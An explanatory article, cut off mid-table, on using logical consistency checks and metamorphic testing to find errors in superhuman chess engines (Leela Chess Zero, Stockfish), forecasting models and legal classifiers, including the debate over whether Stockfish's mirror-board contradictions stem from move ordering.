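# Logical consistency checks on superhuman game engines and forecasting models

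## What is a consistency check, and what does a failed one prove?

A consistency check is a way to find errors in a system whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong. The tester asks the system several related questions and compares its answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the example of a model that forecasts sport. Suppose the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup, and a lower chance, say 40%, of surviving the group stage, the tournament's opening round. In 2023, three years before the tournament, nobody could tell whether 50% was a good forecast. But a team has to survive the group stage to win the cup, so survival must be at least as likely as victory. The tester can therefore tell that at least one of the two numbers is wrong without knowing anything about Argentina's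 squad.

Chess is the clearest case where such a method would be useful. Anyone can measure a chess engine's strength by counting its wins, but its evaluation of a particular position is much harder to check, because every human who might correct it plays worse than it does. Forecasts are hard to check because the events haven't happened yet, and legal decisions are hard to check because the many people qualified to judge them disagree. Fluri and colleagues tested systems in all three fields.

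### The oracle problem

Software testers knew of this difficulty decades earlier. They call whatever distinguishes a program's correct outputs from its incorrect ones a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when nobody can say what its correct output is. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, the kind people write to find an answer they don't already have.

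One way to check a program is to have another team write an independent program for the same task and see whether the two agree. This helps little with the strongest engine in the world, because when a weaker engine disagrees with it, the weaker one is probably wrong.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed testing a program by comparing its outputs with one another. Testers at the time had little further use for a test once the program had passed it. Chen and colleagues used each passed test to create new ones. They took its input and output, assumed that the program still contained a bug, and built new inputs that would reveal it. They named the method metamorphic testing because the new tests evolve from the old ones.

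One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, *x* and *y*, on a map of roads with known lengths. On a large map, they write, no feasible oracle exists. The tester can confirm that the roads on the returned route are real, but cannot rule out a shorter one. If the roads run both ways, the shortest distance from *y* to *x* must equal that from *x* to *y*. And if the returned route passes through *v*, the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the distance from *x* to *y*. Chen and colleagues planted a single faulty line in such a program and exposed it with follow-up runs that checked relations like these.

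In another of their examples, a program that solves systems of linear equations received three equations in three unknowns and correctly returned (0, 0, 1/3). The testers then swapped two of the equations, which doesn't change the solution, but the program reported that there was none. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the bug, because that answer was correct. The testers found it only by comparing the two runs.

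Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, counts more than 5,450 Google Scholar entries on the method and lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users. He attributes its appeal to the labor it saves. Once someone has thought of a relation, a machine can apply it to millions of inputs without human labels.

### The rule, and what follows when a system breaks it

Fluri and colleagues present their checks as an instance of metamorphic testing and state the general rule as follows. A model *f* receives inputs x₁, x₂, … and returns outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), …. True answers y₁, y₂, … exist, but nobody knows them. The tester chooses a relation P that a human can verify on the inputs, and a relation Q that must hold of the true answers whenever P holds of the inputs. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

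P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the World Cup example, P is "the event in question 1 cannot happen unless the event in question 2 happens", and Q is "answer 1 is no larger than answer 2".

Suppose that P holds and the model's outputs break Q. The true answers satisfy Q, so at least one output is not the true answer. This proof does not use an estimate of the truth. In *Metamorphic testing*, Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018) similarly describe the method's strength, which is that a tester can know that a program is buggy without being able to tell whether the output on the screen is correct.

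The proof doesn't show which output is wrong, and both may be. In ordinary language tasks, a person can often work out which is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, describe a case in which GPT-4 judged whether one sentence follows from another, then changed its verdict when they paraphrased the input. They could tell from reading the sentences that the original verdict was right. Nobody can do this unaided for a chess position that the engine understands better than any human.

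The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the forecasting error. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 that Argentina wins the tournament and 0.4 that it survives the group stage, and let *w* and *s* be the correct probabilities of those two events. Since *w* is no larger than *s*, the gaps (0.5 − *w*) and (*s* − 0.4) add up to at least 0.1, so at least one of the forecasts is off by five percentage points or more. The contradiction doesn't set a maximum, because two forecasts can contradict each other only slightly and both be far from correct. Testers count a contradiction as a violation only if it exceeds a threshold, since a contradiction of 0.001 proves only that one forecast is off by at least 0.0005, which is too small to matter.

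Survival must be at least as probable as victory under any standard for calling a forecast right, whether that standard is the best use of the evidence available in 2023 or the eventual result written as 0 or 1. The argument therefore holds even if one objects that a single tournament, which Argentina either wins or does not, has no one "right" probability.

Testers use rules that rest on different assumptions. An invariance rule requires the same answer for inputs that differ only in ways that cannot matter. For example, if White and Black swap set-ups on the chessboard and the turn to move also switches, the player to move has the same prospects as before. A monotonicity rule requires answers to move in one direction, or not at all, as the input changes. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2036 should not be slower than the forecast for 2028. Probability rules come from mathematics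 and apply to any subject. The chance that women make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they make up half or less must sum to 100%. A more demanding probability rule is Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), where P(A | B) is the chance of A given that B happens. Both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen, so a forecaster that gives all four probabilities has in effect calculated that chance in two ways.

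A consistency check can test whether a model orders cases sensibly even when people dispute the right answer to each one. For example, people may disagree about whether a given suspect should get bail, but a worse criminal record should not turn a refusal into a release. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects along with altered versions of each. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one.

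The formula above doesn't quite fit the route test, because P covers only the inputs and Chen and colleagues took the halfway point *v* from the program's own output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a broader definition, a relation over all the inputs and outputs taken together. One of the chess checks in Fluri and colleagues also needs this definition, because it plays the engine's best move and then tests whether the engine's evaluation of the game has changed. The logic of the proof is the same under the broader definition.

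### False alarms and missed errors

Fluri and colleagues use two words from logic for the quality of a check. A check is sound if every violation it turns up is a real error. It is complete if it turns up every error. They aim for soundness and accept that they will miss things. (Barr and colleagues apply the same two words to what an oracle accepts, so that for them a sound oracle is one that never passes a wrong output. What Fluri and colleagues call soundness is completeness in their survey.)

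The proof in the last section depends on the premise that Q must hold of the true answers. In chess this is nearly certain, because the rules guarantee it. *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines the relations as "necessary properties" of the function under test, and the relation for a mirrored board fits that definition. The relation that the 100-metre record never rises fits a little less well, because the record went back up when athletics officials struck out Ben Johnson's 9.83 seconds after he admitted to doping.

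Consistency checks are least sound when they test language. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 different relations. Some relations require the output to stay the same, for instance when the tester paraphrases the input. Others require it to change in a particular way. If the tester swaps the two parties to a one-way relationship, for example, the model should report the opposite relationship. On average, 18% of the tests failed. Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the failures by hand and, by Terragni's figure, about 62% were real errors. In the rest, a paraphrase or a planted misspelling had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. If those 937 were typical, closer to 11% of the tests exposed a real error. Older language software produces false alarms at a similar rate, which suggests that the relations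 are at fault rather than the models. So a violation rate from a paraphrase check means little until someone has read a sample of the violations. Fluri and colleagues filtered their paraphrases by hand but concede that some unsound ones may remain.

They also note that a check can go wrong in a subtler way when a prediction changes the thing it predicts. If people act on a forecast, the right answer to a question can depend on the answer the model gives, so two related questions put to separate copies of the model may no longer be about the same world. The framework does not currently handle such cases.

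If a check is sound, a single violation proves that the model is not always consistent, because that would require it to be consistent on every possible input. Proving that a model satisfies a rule on all inputs is hard for most rules. For some rules, computer scientists have shown that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method can handle large cases.

Passing many consistency tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can be consistent and useless. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything gives a question and its negation a total of 100%, gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased, satisfies Bayes' rule, and gives Argentina's survival a probability no lower than its victory. It would fail on a question with three possible outcomes, since its answers would add up to 150%. An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass every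 mirror test.

The other reason is that the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Fluri and colleagues took a classifier that predicts whether a court case involves a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, and reworded one fact in each case file. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier seldom changed its verdict, and then only when it had been close to undecided. When they reworded the fact to which the classifier gave most weight, half of its "no breach" verdicts flipped. A tester who ran only the random version would have concluded that the same classifier was very consistent.

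### Asking the same question twice

Some systems give different answers when asked the same question twice. Language models choose words partly at random, and OpenAI's models vary somewhat even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. Answers to two related questions may therefore conflict only because of this variation.

Averaging several answers, or taking their median, reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a model that tends to answer around 30% to one wording of a question and 60% to another. Fluri and colleagues therefore took the median of several answers before making any comparisons. Their paraphrase check measures the largest gap among the forecasts for four wordings of a question. As a control, they asked one wording four times. The number of forecasts needed to match because the largest gap among random draws tends to grow with the number of draws. Chance accounted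 for less than 20% of the strong violations (gaps above 0.2), so most of them came from the change of wording.

Older work on metamorphic testing allowed for randomness by not requiring outputs to be exactly equal. In the "statistical" versions that Barr and colleagues describe, the tester runs the program many times on each input and checks whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Randomness is hardly a problem in the chess tests by Fluri and colleagues, because they configured their main engine, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, to give the same answer every time.

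As Fluri and colleagues say, a model that often contradicts itself by chance alone is still a poor adviser on anything serious. But consistency checks are meant to detect a different defect.

### Engines and forecasters

A modern chess engine has two parts. The first is a function that takes a position and returns an evaluation, a number that shows which player stands better and by how much. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, the scale runs from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move wins), and a number in between is the expected result. In Leela, this function is a trained neural network. Stockfish, another very strong engine, can use either a smaller network or a formula that human experts designed.

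The other part is search. The engine tries out sequences of moves and replies, evaluates the positions they lead to, and uses the results to revise its evaluation of the current position. Testers measure the amount of search in nodes (positions examined) or depth (half-moves ahead). In Fluri and colleagues' standard set-up, Leela examined 400 nodes per position. The final evaluation an engine reports therefore depends on both the network's training and the search.

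A network that answers without any search is called an amortized evaluator because the computation spent once on training is spread over all its later answers, each of which takes only a single pass through the network. An experienced player who can tell at a glance that a certain ending is lost is doing something similar. Such judgements can be excellent on average and still be inconsistent with each other. Unless its builders wrote the symmetry in, a network will give a position and its rotated copy the same number only if it has learned to. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a probability falls somewhere between an amortized evaluator and a system that searches.

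A perfect player would rate every chess position as exactly −1, 0 or 1, so an evaluation of 0.3 expresses uncertainty, as a probability does. The mirror check still works, because a position and its mirror image should get the same evaluation even when it is uncertain.

A forecaster here gives a probability to each question about a future event. A single outcome seldom shows whether that probability was good. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 70% chance don't happen three times in ten. So people score forecasters over many questions. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

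The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by stating their honest probability. If an event has probability *q*, a forecaster that states *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic score has the same property, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily. It is −ln *p* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. If the event does not happen, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong has a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

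Both scores have to wait for the outcome, and a consistency check does not. There is a connection between them all the same. Take the forecasts of 50% for the cup and 40% for the group stage, and replace both with 45%, the nearest pair that obeys the rule. The average Brier score over the two questions is then:

| What happens to Argentina | 50% and 40% | 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the cup | 0.3050 | 0.3025 |
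| Survives the group stage, does not win | 0.3050 | 0.2525 |
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.2050 | 0.2025 |

The repaired pair scores better in every case, so we know before any match is played that the contradiction worsens the forecaster's score. A careful bettor could also exploit it with a Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. But a contradictory pair is guaranteed to score worse only than its own repair, not than every consistent forecast. Another forecaster might say 5% and 5%, which is consistent, but if Argentina got through the group and then lost, that forecaster would score 0.4525, much worse than the one that contradicted itself.

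## How often does Leela Chess Zero contradict itself?

Fluri and colleagues ran 1.4 million consistency tests on Leela Chess Zero, and the engine passed nearly all of them. In a few hundred cases, though, its two evaluations were so far apart that a beginner who knows the rules could tell one had to be wrong.

### Why the evaluations should match

A chess player sometimes has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. Playing this forced move can't help or harm the player, so the positions before and after it should get the same evaluation. Leela scores every position from the perspective of the player to move, so the sign should flip. If it gives White +0.3 before the move, it should give Black −0.3 afterwards.

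The recommended-move check extends this idea to positions where the player has a choice. The tester asks Leela for its best move, plays it, and asks for a new evaluation. Fluri and colleagues define Leela's evaluation of a position as its evaluation of the best move it found there, so both numbers describe the position after that move and should agree closely even if the move is a mistake. The numbers can differ slightly because Leela evaluates a move by averaging over the positions it examined beyond that move, and the average can shift when the search starts one move later. Fluri and colleagues allow for a drift of order 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes. With 400 nodes that is roughly 0.0025, a twentieth of the smallest gap they count.

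Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change which player is winning, as long as there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires a king and a rook on their original squares. Without them, the rules don't depend on the board's orientation, so the tester can rotate it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflect it across its horizontal axis, its vertical axis or either diagonal. Lichess, an online chess site, describes how Song and colleagues gave language models rotated, reflected and color-swapped positions in 2025 for the same reason.

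The last check, which Fluri and colleagues call position mirroring, swaps the two sides. Unlike the rotations, it works for any position, including those with pawns or castling rights.

All four checks compare Leela's evaluations rather than the moves it would choose. Fluri and colleagues explain in a blog post about the paper that two engines with radically different evaluations of a position can easily pick the same move, and that a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good moves.

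### The positions and the engine

To test forced moves, recommended moves and side swaps, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of games between strong human players. They used only middle-game positions because people have studied openings and endings heavily and partly solved them. Chess has no agreed definition of the middle game, so they defined it as any position after move 15 with at least ten pieces in total. These had to include at least six pieces other than kings and pawns, or at least seven if there was no queen.

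Positions with plenty of pieces but no pawns are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues randomly generated 200,000 such positions to test the board transformations. Each had eight pieces, with the same four on both sides, including the king. Leela evaluated each board and seven transformed copies, and the test result was the largest difference in evaluation.

The standard search of 400 nodes is far smaller than the one Leela would run in a tournament. A chess player who commented on Fluri and colleagues' post objected that with so small a search Leela might be weaker than the best humans, so the experiment would not be testing a superhuman system. One of the authors replied with a published estimate that a 2021 version of Leela had a rating of about 3,000 at 100 nodes and 3,300 at 1,000. No human has reached 2,900. Leela contributors also told the authors that newer versions are probably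 superhuman at only 20 nodes. The critic later withdrew most of the objection and accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes.

### What a gap of 0.5 means

Leela rates positions from −1 to 1, but chess players more often count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that counting a draw as half a win makes the evaluation an expected game score rather than a probability of winning.

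Let *W*, *D* and *L* be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's evaluation is *q* = *W* − *L*, and the expected number of points per game is *W* + *D*/2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the expected number of points equals (1 + *q*)/2. A gap of 0.5 between two evaluations is therefore a quarter of a point per game.

If Leela evaluates a position at 0 and its rotated copy at 0.5, the first evaluation means that the player to move should score 50 points in 100 games, and the second means 75, for instance from 50 wins and 50 draws. Under the standard rating formula, a player who scores 75% against an opponent is about 190 rating points stronger, roughly the difference between a good club player and a much better one. A gap of 0.05 is worth only 2.5 points in 100 games, which few players would notice.

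### The results

An earlier version of the paper gives the share of tests in which the gap exceeded each threshold:

| Check | Tests | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |
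| Side swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

In the revised version, the results for board transformations are slightly worse, with 20.2% of gaps above 0.05 and 0.09% above 0.5. The results for side swaps stay at 0.4% and under 0.01%.

Most of Leela's contradictions are small. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of the 200,000 synthetic boards, or about 40,000. The gap exceeded 0.5 on only about 180 boards, or one in 1,100. In one of the worst cases, rotating the board changed Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%.

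Part of the difference in results between board transformations and side swaps comes from how Fluri and colleagues counted. They compared two evaluations for a side swap but took the largest difference among several for a board transformation, which gave each board more chances to exceed the threshold.

Leela's design probably explains much of the rest. Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*, asked on Leela's forum whether the program turns the board around between moves. Another user answered that the networks always receive the position from White's side, and that the program converts it when Black is to move. A position and its side-swapped twin therefore reach the network as nearly the same input, so it would be surprising if the network rated them very differently. The 0.4% must come from something else, perhaps the search or some other part of the input. Leela's builders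 did not program in the rotations, and the network had few examples to learn them from because such boards seldom arise in a game. The low rate for side swaps reflects the program's design, so it is poor evidence that training makes a network consistent.

### A recommended move that loses

One of the recommended-move failures comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela searches its 400 nodes and recommends Re8 (rook to e8). It estimates that Black has a 68% chance of winning.

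The tester plays Re8, the move Leela recommended, and changes nothing else. It is now White's turn, so Leela evaluates the new position from White's side, and the tester converts the result back to Black's. Black's estimated chance of winning is now 0%.

A contradiction usually doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. In this case, Leela's 68% evaluation of Re8 was wrong, because the move is a blunder that gives White an opportunity to checkmate. Even a human much weaker than Leela can follow the checkmate.

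The percentages in this example are chances of winning, which Fluri and colleagues calculate as (*q* + 1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is Leela's estimate of the chance of a draw. A 68% chance of winning leaves at most 32% for a draw, so *q* was between 0.36 and 0.68 before the move. If Leela's evaluation after the move reflected the checkmate, *q* fell to about −1. The gap would then be at least 1.36, and Re8 would be one of the fewer than 40 recommended moves, out of 400,000, with a gap above 1.

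The likely cause is how Leela divides its search. Its network returns a value for the position and a probability for each legal move, and the search uses these to allocate most of its nodes to the most promising moves. Before Re8 was played, Leela split 400 nodes among all of Black's moves and the replies to each. If the network gave White's best reply a low probability, the search may have spent very few nodes on it. After Re8, all 400 nodes went to White's options.

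The critic in the comments re-ran some of the published examples on a similar version of Leela. It found the winning move on both boards of one mirrored pair after about 12,000 nodes. In general, more search makes the contradictions rarer. In another example, the critic's version gave a pawnless position a high evaluation within 125 nodes. Fluri and colleagues answered that a particular pair of positions may not produce the same error in another version, but that their early trials suggested similar results overall. A single example like Re8 therefore shows a large error in one version of Leela that another version may not make.

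### Searching for violations on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find large gaps, because only one board in 1,100 has one and each board has to be evaluated in several orientations. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting, combining and altering them over many generations.

Their algorithm begins with 1,000 random pawnless boards. It scores each board by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the original and of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. Boards with larger gaps are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The algorithm then pairs boards and exchanges pieces between them. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on another, it can trade the two knights for the two bishops, so both sides still have equal forces on each board.

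After that, the algorithm makes a small random change to every board. It may move a piece to an empty square, rotate or flip the board, play a legal move that captures nothing, hand the turn to the other player, or replace one type of piece with another for both sides. It repeats the whole process for up to 20 generations and then starts again with new random boards, until it has examined 50,000 positions. The method needs only Leela's evaluations, so a tester could use it on an engine whose network is secret.

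Fluri and colleagues compared it with random sampling at 1,600 nodes, four times their usual search, and ran it three times:

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | < 0.01% |
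| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05 than random sampling and about as many above 0.1. It found two to three times as many above 0.25, four to ten times as many above 0.5, and eight to twenty times as many above 0.75. In 50,000 boards, random sampling found about 25 with a gap above 0.5. The algorithm's best run found about 250, and only that run found any gap above 1.

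Oddly, an algorithm that selects for large gaps ends up with fewer small ones. This may be because the rows count different things. The algorithm scores a board only on its 180-degree rotation, whereas the main experiment took the largest difference over all the transformations. If the random row also uses the largest difference, random sampling has an advantage, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effectiveness.

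The results in the earlier version of the paper fit this explanation. With random sampling at 1,600 nodes, only 3.7% of gaps were above 0.05 and 0.01% were above 0.5, and the algorithm found a larger share at every threshold up to 0.75. The claim that the algorithm finds up to 40 times as many failures as random sampling comes from that version, and compares 0.4% with 0.01% at the 0.5 threshold. The revised figures support a factor of about 20 at most. Both versions show that Leela has large errors that a tester with a fixed budget would mostly miss by sampling at random.

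### How common are the errors?

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. So for at least 0.09% of the synthetic boards, Leela made an error that large on either the board itself or one of its copies. The true share could be higher, because the checks miss cases where Leela makes the same mistake on both boards.

The rate also holds only for the kind of position the tester sampled. The board-transformation figures come from random arrangements of pieces that chess players almost never see, so they are a poor guide to Leela's errors in real games. The other three checks used positions from real games, and the recommended-move check is the closest to how people use an engine. It found a gap above 0.5 in 0.02% of positions, or one in 5,000. At that rate, if Leela made 30 middle-game decisions per game, it would contradict itself about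 once in 170 games. This estimate is also rough, because the positions came from games between humans, and Leela's own games may lead to different ones.

The genetic algorithm can show that Leela contradicts itself, but not how often, because it breeds boards to have large gaps and its violation rate depends on how hard it searches. In its results, 0.5% of boards had a gap above 0.5, but that is a share of the boards it bred for such gaps. Many of those boards are also closely related, so 250 violations may come from far fewer distinct weaknesses.

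Researchers can count Leela's errors directly in endings with up to seven pieces, because computers have solved all of these positions and stored the results in tables. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) gave Leela about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces and counted the moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a strong network and a limit of 400 nodes, Leela made 714 such mistakes, or about one per 29,000 positions. More than half of them, 423, came from endings in which each side has a king and one pawn.

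Those results and the violation rates measure different things. Haque and colleagues used an older version of Leela on much simpler positions, and they counted wrong moves. An engine can badly misjudge a position and still find the right move, since it only has to rate that move above the alternatives. They also treated symmetric positions as one and left testing whether Leela's decisions are consistent across them to future work. The synthetic boards that Fluri and colleagues used for that test have eight pieces, one more than the tables cover.

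## Are Stockfish's contradictions faults?

Stockfish contradicts itself too, and two teams of researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. One team tested the engine in 2023 and reported inconsistent evaluations. Another repeated the tests, got nearly the same numbers, and concluded that nothing in Stockfish needed fixing. The dispute is mainly over whether "fault" means a wrong answer or a mistake in the code.

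### The 2023 tests

In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), Méndez, Benito Parejo and colleagues ran Stockfish 15, then the latest version, on more than 40,000 positions. These included random arrangements of pieces, endgames, checkmate problems and some positions from real games. Stockfish searched each position to depth 10, which is five moves by each player.

Three of the relations are symmetries. The axis relation reflects the board from left to right, the diagonal relation reflects a pawnless board along the line from a1 to h8, and the mirror relation swaps White and Black, like the side swap in the Leela tests. Another relation requires the advantage to stay about the same after Stockfish's best move. The last one, called "better", replaces a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, and requires that player's evaluation not to fall. This relation fails in rare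 positions where a rook would win but a queen takes away the opponent's last legal move, which makes the game a draw.

Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a positive number means that White is ahead. Two evaluations that differ by 100 centipawns may or may not disagree about anything important, so Méndez and colleagues used two thresholds. After allowing for any swap of colors, a pair of evaluations *x* and *y* is a violation only if

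|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ and |x − y| > ε.

δ is often set to 0.25 and ε to 25 centipawns. With those settings, evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 pass, because the relative gap is 100/2,100, or about 0.05, and the player is winning easily either way. Evaluations of 50 and 150, a slight edge and a comfortable one, are also 100 centipawns apart, but they fail because their relative gap is 0.5. Evaluations of 5 and 15 have the same relative gap of 0.5 but pass, because a difference of 10 centipawns is too small to matter.

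For the mirror relation, about 31% of positions failed at strict thresholds (δ = 0.05, ε = 10) and about 10% at loose ones (δ = 0.5, ε = 100). A position fails at the loose thresholds when the two evaluations are more than a pawn apart and either favor opposite players or differ by more than a factor of three. Méndez and colleagues found deviations for all their relations and concluded that their tool identifies issues in Stockfish. They guessed that the order in which Stockfish examines moves might be the cause, but had no direct evidence.

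### The replication

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, doubted that we can learn much about Stockfish from a search to depth 10. They interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, and all four called that depth too shallow for any purpose. One player said chess.com analyzes games at depth 18 and still makes mistakes. Others wanted a depth of at least 25 or 30.

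Before changing anything, they reran the original code on the original positions and got very similar violation rates. The percentages above come from this rerun. Counts for small samples were less stable. Méndez and colleagues had found four mirror violations in the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match, and the rerun found one. The evaluations had barely changed, but a difference of a few centipawns can move a pair across a threshold.

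Martin and colleagues then searched the same positions to depths 15 and 20, expecting the contradictions to become rarer. On average across the thresholds, the share of mirror violations rose by 6.9 percentage points and that of best-move violations by 5.9. Axis and diagonal violations fell, but only by 1.9 and 1.6 points. Martin and colleagues accept that this refutes their hypothesis for the original collection.

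The results were different on the 600 or so positions from real games. At depth 10 the average mirror violation rate was about the same as before, but the gaps were smaller, so only about 1% of positions failed at loose thresholds instead of 10%. More search did help on these positions. Searching to depth 20 reduced mirror violations by 7.7 points on average, best-move violations by 7.2 and axis violations by 6.9.

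Another test used 21,000 positions from Lichess games, taken at moves 10, 20, 30 and 40, by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, the axis relation failed for 3.4% of the positions on average across the thresholds, and for almost none when ε was above 30 centipawns. The true rate may be lower, because if the sample included positions in which a player could still castle, the reflected boards were not equivalent and some of the violations are false alarms.

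The version of Stockfish mattered less. On the original positions at depth 10, Stockfish 16 had 3.7 points fewer mirror violations and 0.9 points fewer axis violations than Stockfish 15. At depth 20, the axis difference grew to 5.2 points. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the newer version also dropped the formula that human experts had designed and now evaluates positions only with neural networks.

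### Do the contradictions disappear with enough search?

Martin and colleagues claim that every position has a depth beyond which Stockfish no longer violates the relations. Something like this must be true in principle, because chess is finite and a search to the end of every line would give both boards the correct result. But no computer can finish such a search, so the claim matters in practice only if the contradictions stop at depths people can reach.

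One test used 200 realistic positions, excluding endgames that computers have already solved, and let Stockfish search each for up to 15 minutes with no limit on depth. In every case the violations stopped at some depth. This is good evidence that most contradictions are temporary, but it doesn't show that they are temporary in "any given position". With no exceptions in 200 trials, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Violations might also have returned if the searches had run longer.

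One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. In a position from a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 satisfied the mirror relation at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, it gave White +0.66 pawns on the original board. On the mirrored board, where the colors are swapped, it should have given −0.66 but gave −2.17, so the same player was slightly better on one board and winning on the other. The relation failed again at depths 22 and 24, then held from 25 to 30, the last depth in the plot. Anyone who had stopped at depth 19, after eight consistent results in a row, would have thought the two evaluations had settled.

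They describe another position, already about ten pawns in one player's favor, in which Stockfish 15 still broke the relation at depth 25 but Stockfish 16 did not.

### How a mirrored board gets a different number

Both teams suspected that the cause is the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Chess programmers knew of this cause long before either study. In *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, a thread on the programming forum TalkChess, tissatussa asked why Stockfish gave a position and its color-reversed copy different evaluations. Other users compared only the static evaluations, which Stockfish computes without searching ahead. In Stockfish 8, which used the experts' formula, these matched exactly, at 0.70 pawns for the player to move, so the difference had to come from the search.

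The contradiction starts with the order of the list of legal moves. Programs like Stockfish store the board as strings of 64 bits, one bit per square, and find the pieces by scanning each string. The scan might reach a knight on b1 before a knight on g1, and so list its moves first. If the tester reflects the board, the knights swap places but the scan still runs in the same direction, so the knight that came first now comes second.

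Stockfish then searches to depth 1, depth 2, depth 3 and so on, using the results from each depth to choose which moves to examine first at the next. At the start it has no results to use, so it follows the arbitrary order of the list.

Stockfish also skips lines that cannot affect its choice, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has found that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead. It then finds a reply to move B that leaves White half a pawn behind. Move B is worse than move A however Black's other replies turn out, so Stockfish doesn't examine them. If it had started with move B, it would have had nothing to compare that move with and would have had to examine more of Black's replies.

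Martin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to alpha-beta pruning, but their explanation is missing a step. On its own, this pruning changes only how much work the search does. If the program examines every remaining line to the same depth, it reaches the same evaluation regardless of move order.

A forum user called bob explained in his answer to tissatussa that engines also reduce the search depth for some moves, and a different move order means different reductions. Engines typically search moves late in the list less deeply, because the ordering is meant to put the best moves first. Suppose a quiet move wins a piece eight half-moves later. If it is near the top of the list, the engine may search it to depth 10 and find the win. If it is near the bottom, the engine may search it only to depth 7 and miss the win. The engine then evaluates the two boards differently, and because each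 result influences the move order at the next depth, the differences between the searches can grow. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* compares this to the butterfly effect in chaos theory.

### What happened when the researchers fixed the order

To test whether the order of moves causes the contradictions, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code. One version sorted the legal moves by Stockfish's internal number for each move. A matching version for the transformed board translated each move back to the original board before sorting, so that both versions examined equivalent moves in the same order. The researchers counted a difference in evaluation as explained by move order if it disappeared completely.

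| Relation | Positions | Explained at depth 10 | Explained at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Random | 95.4% | 10.0% |
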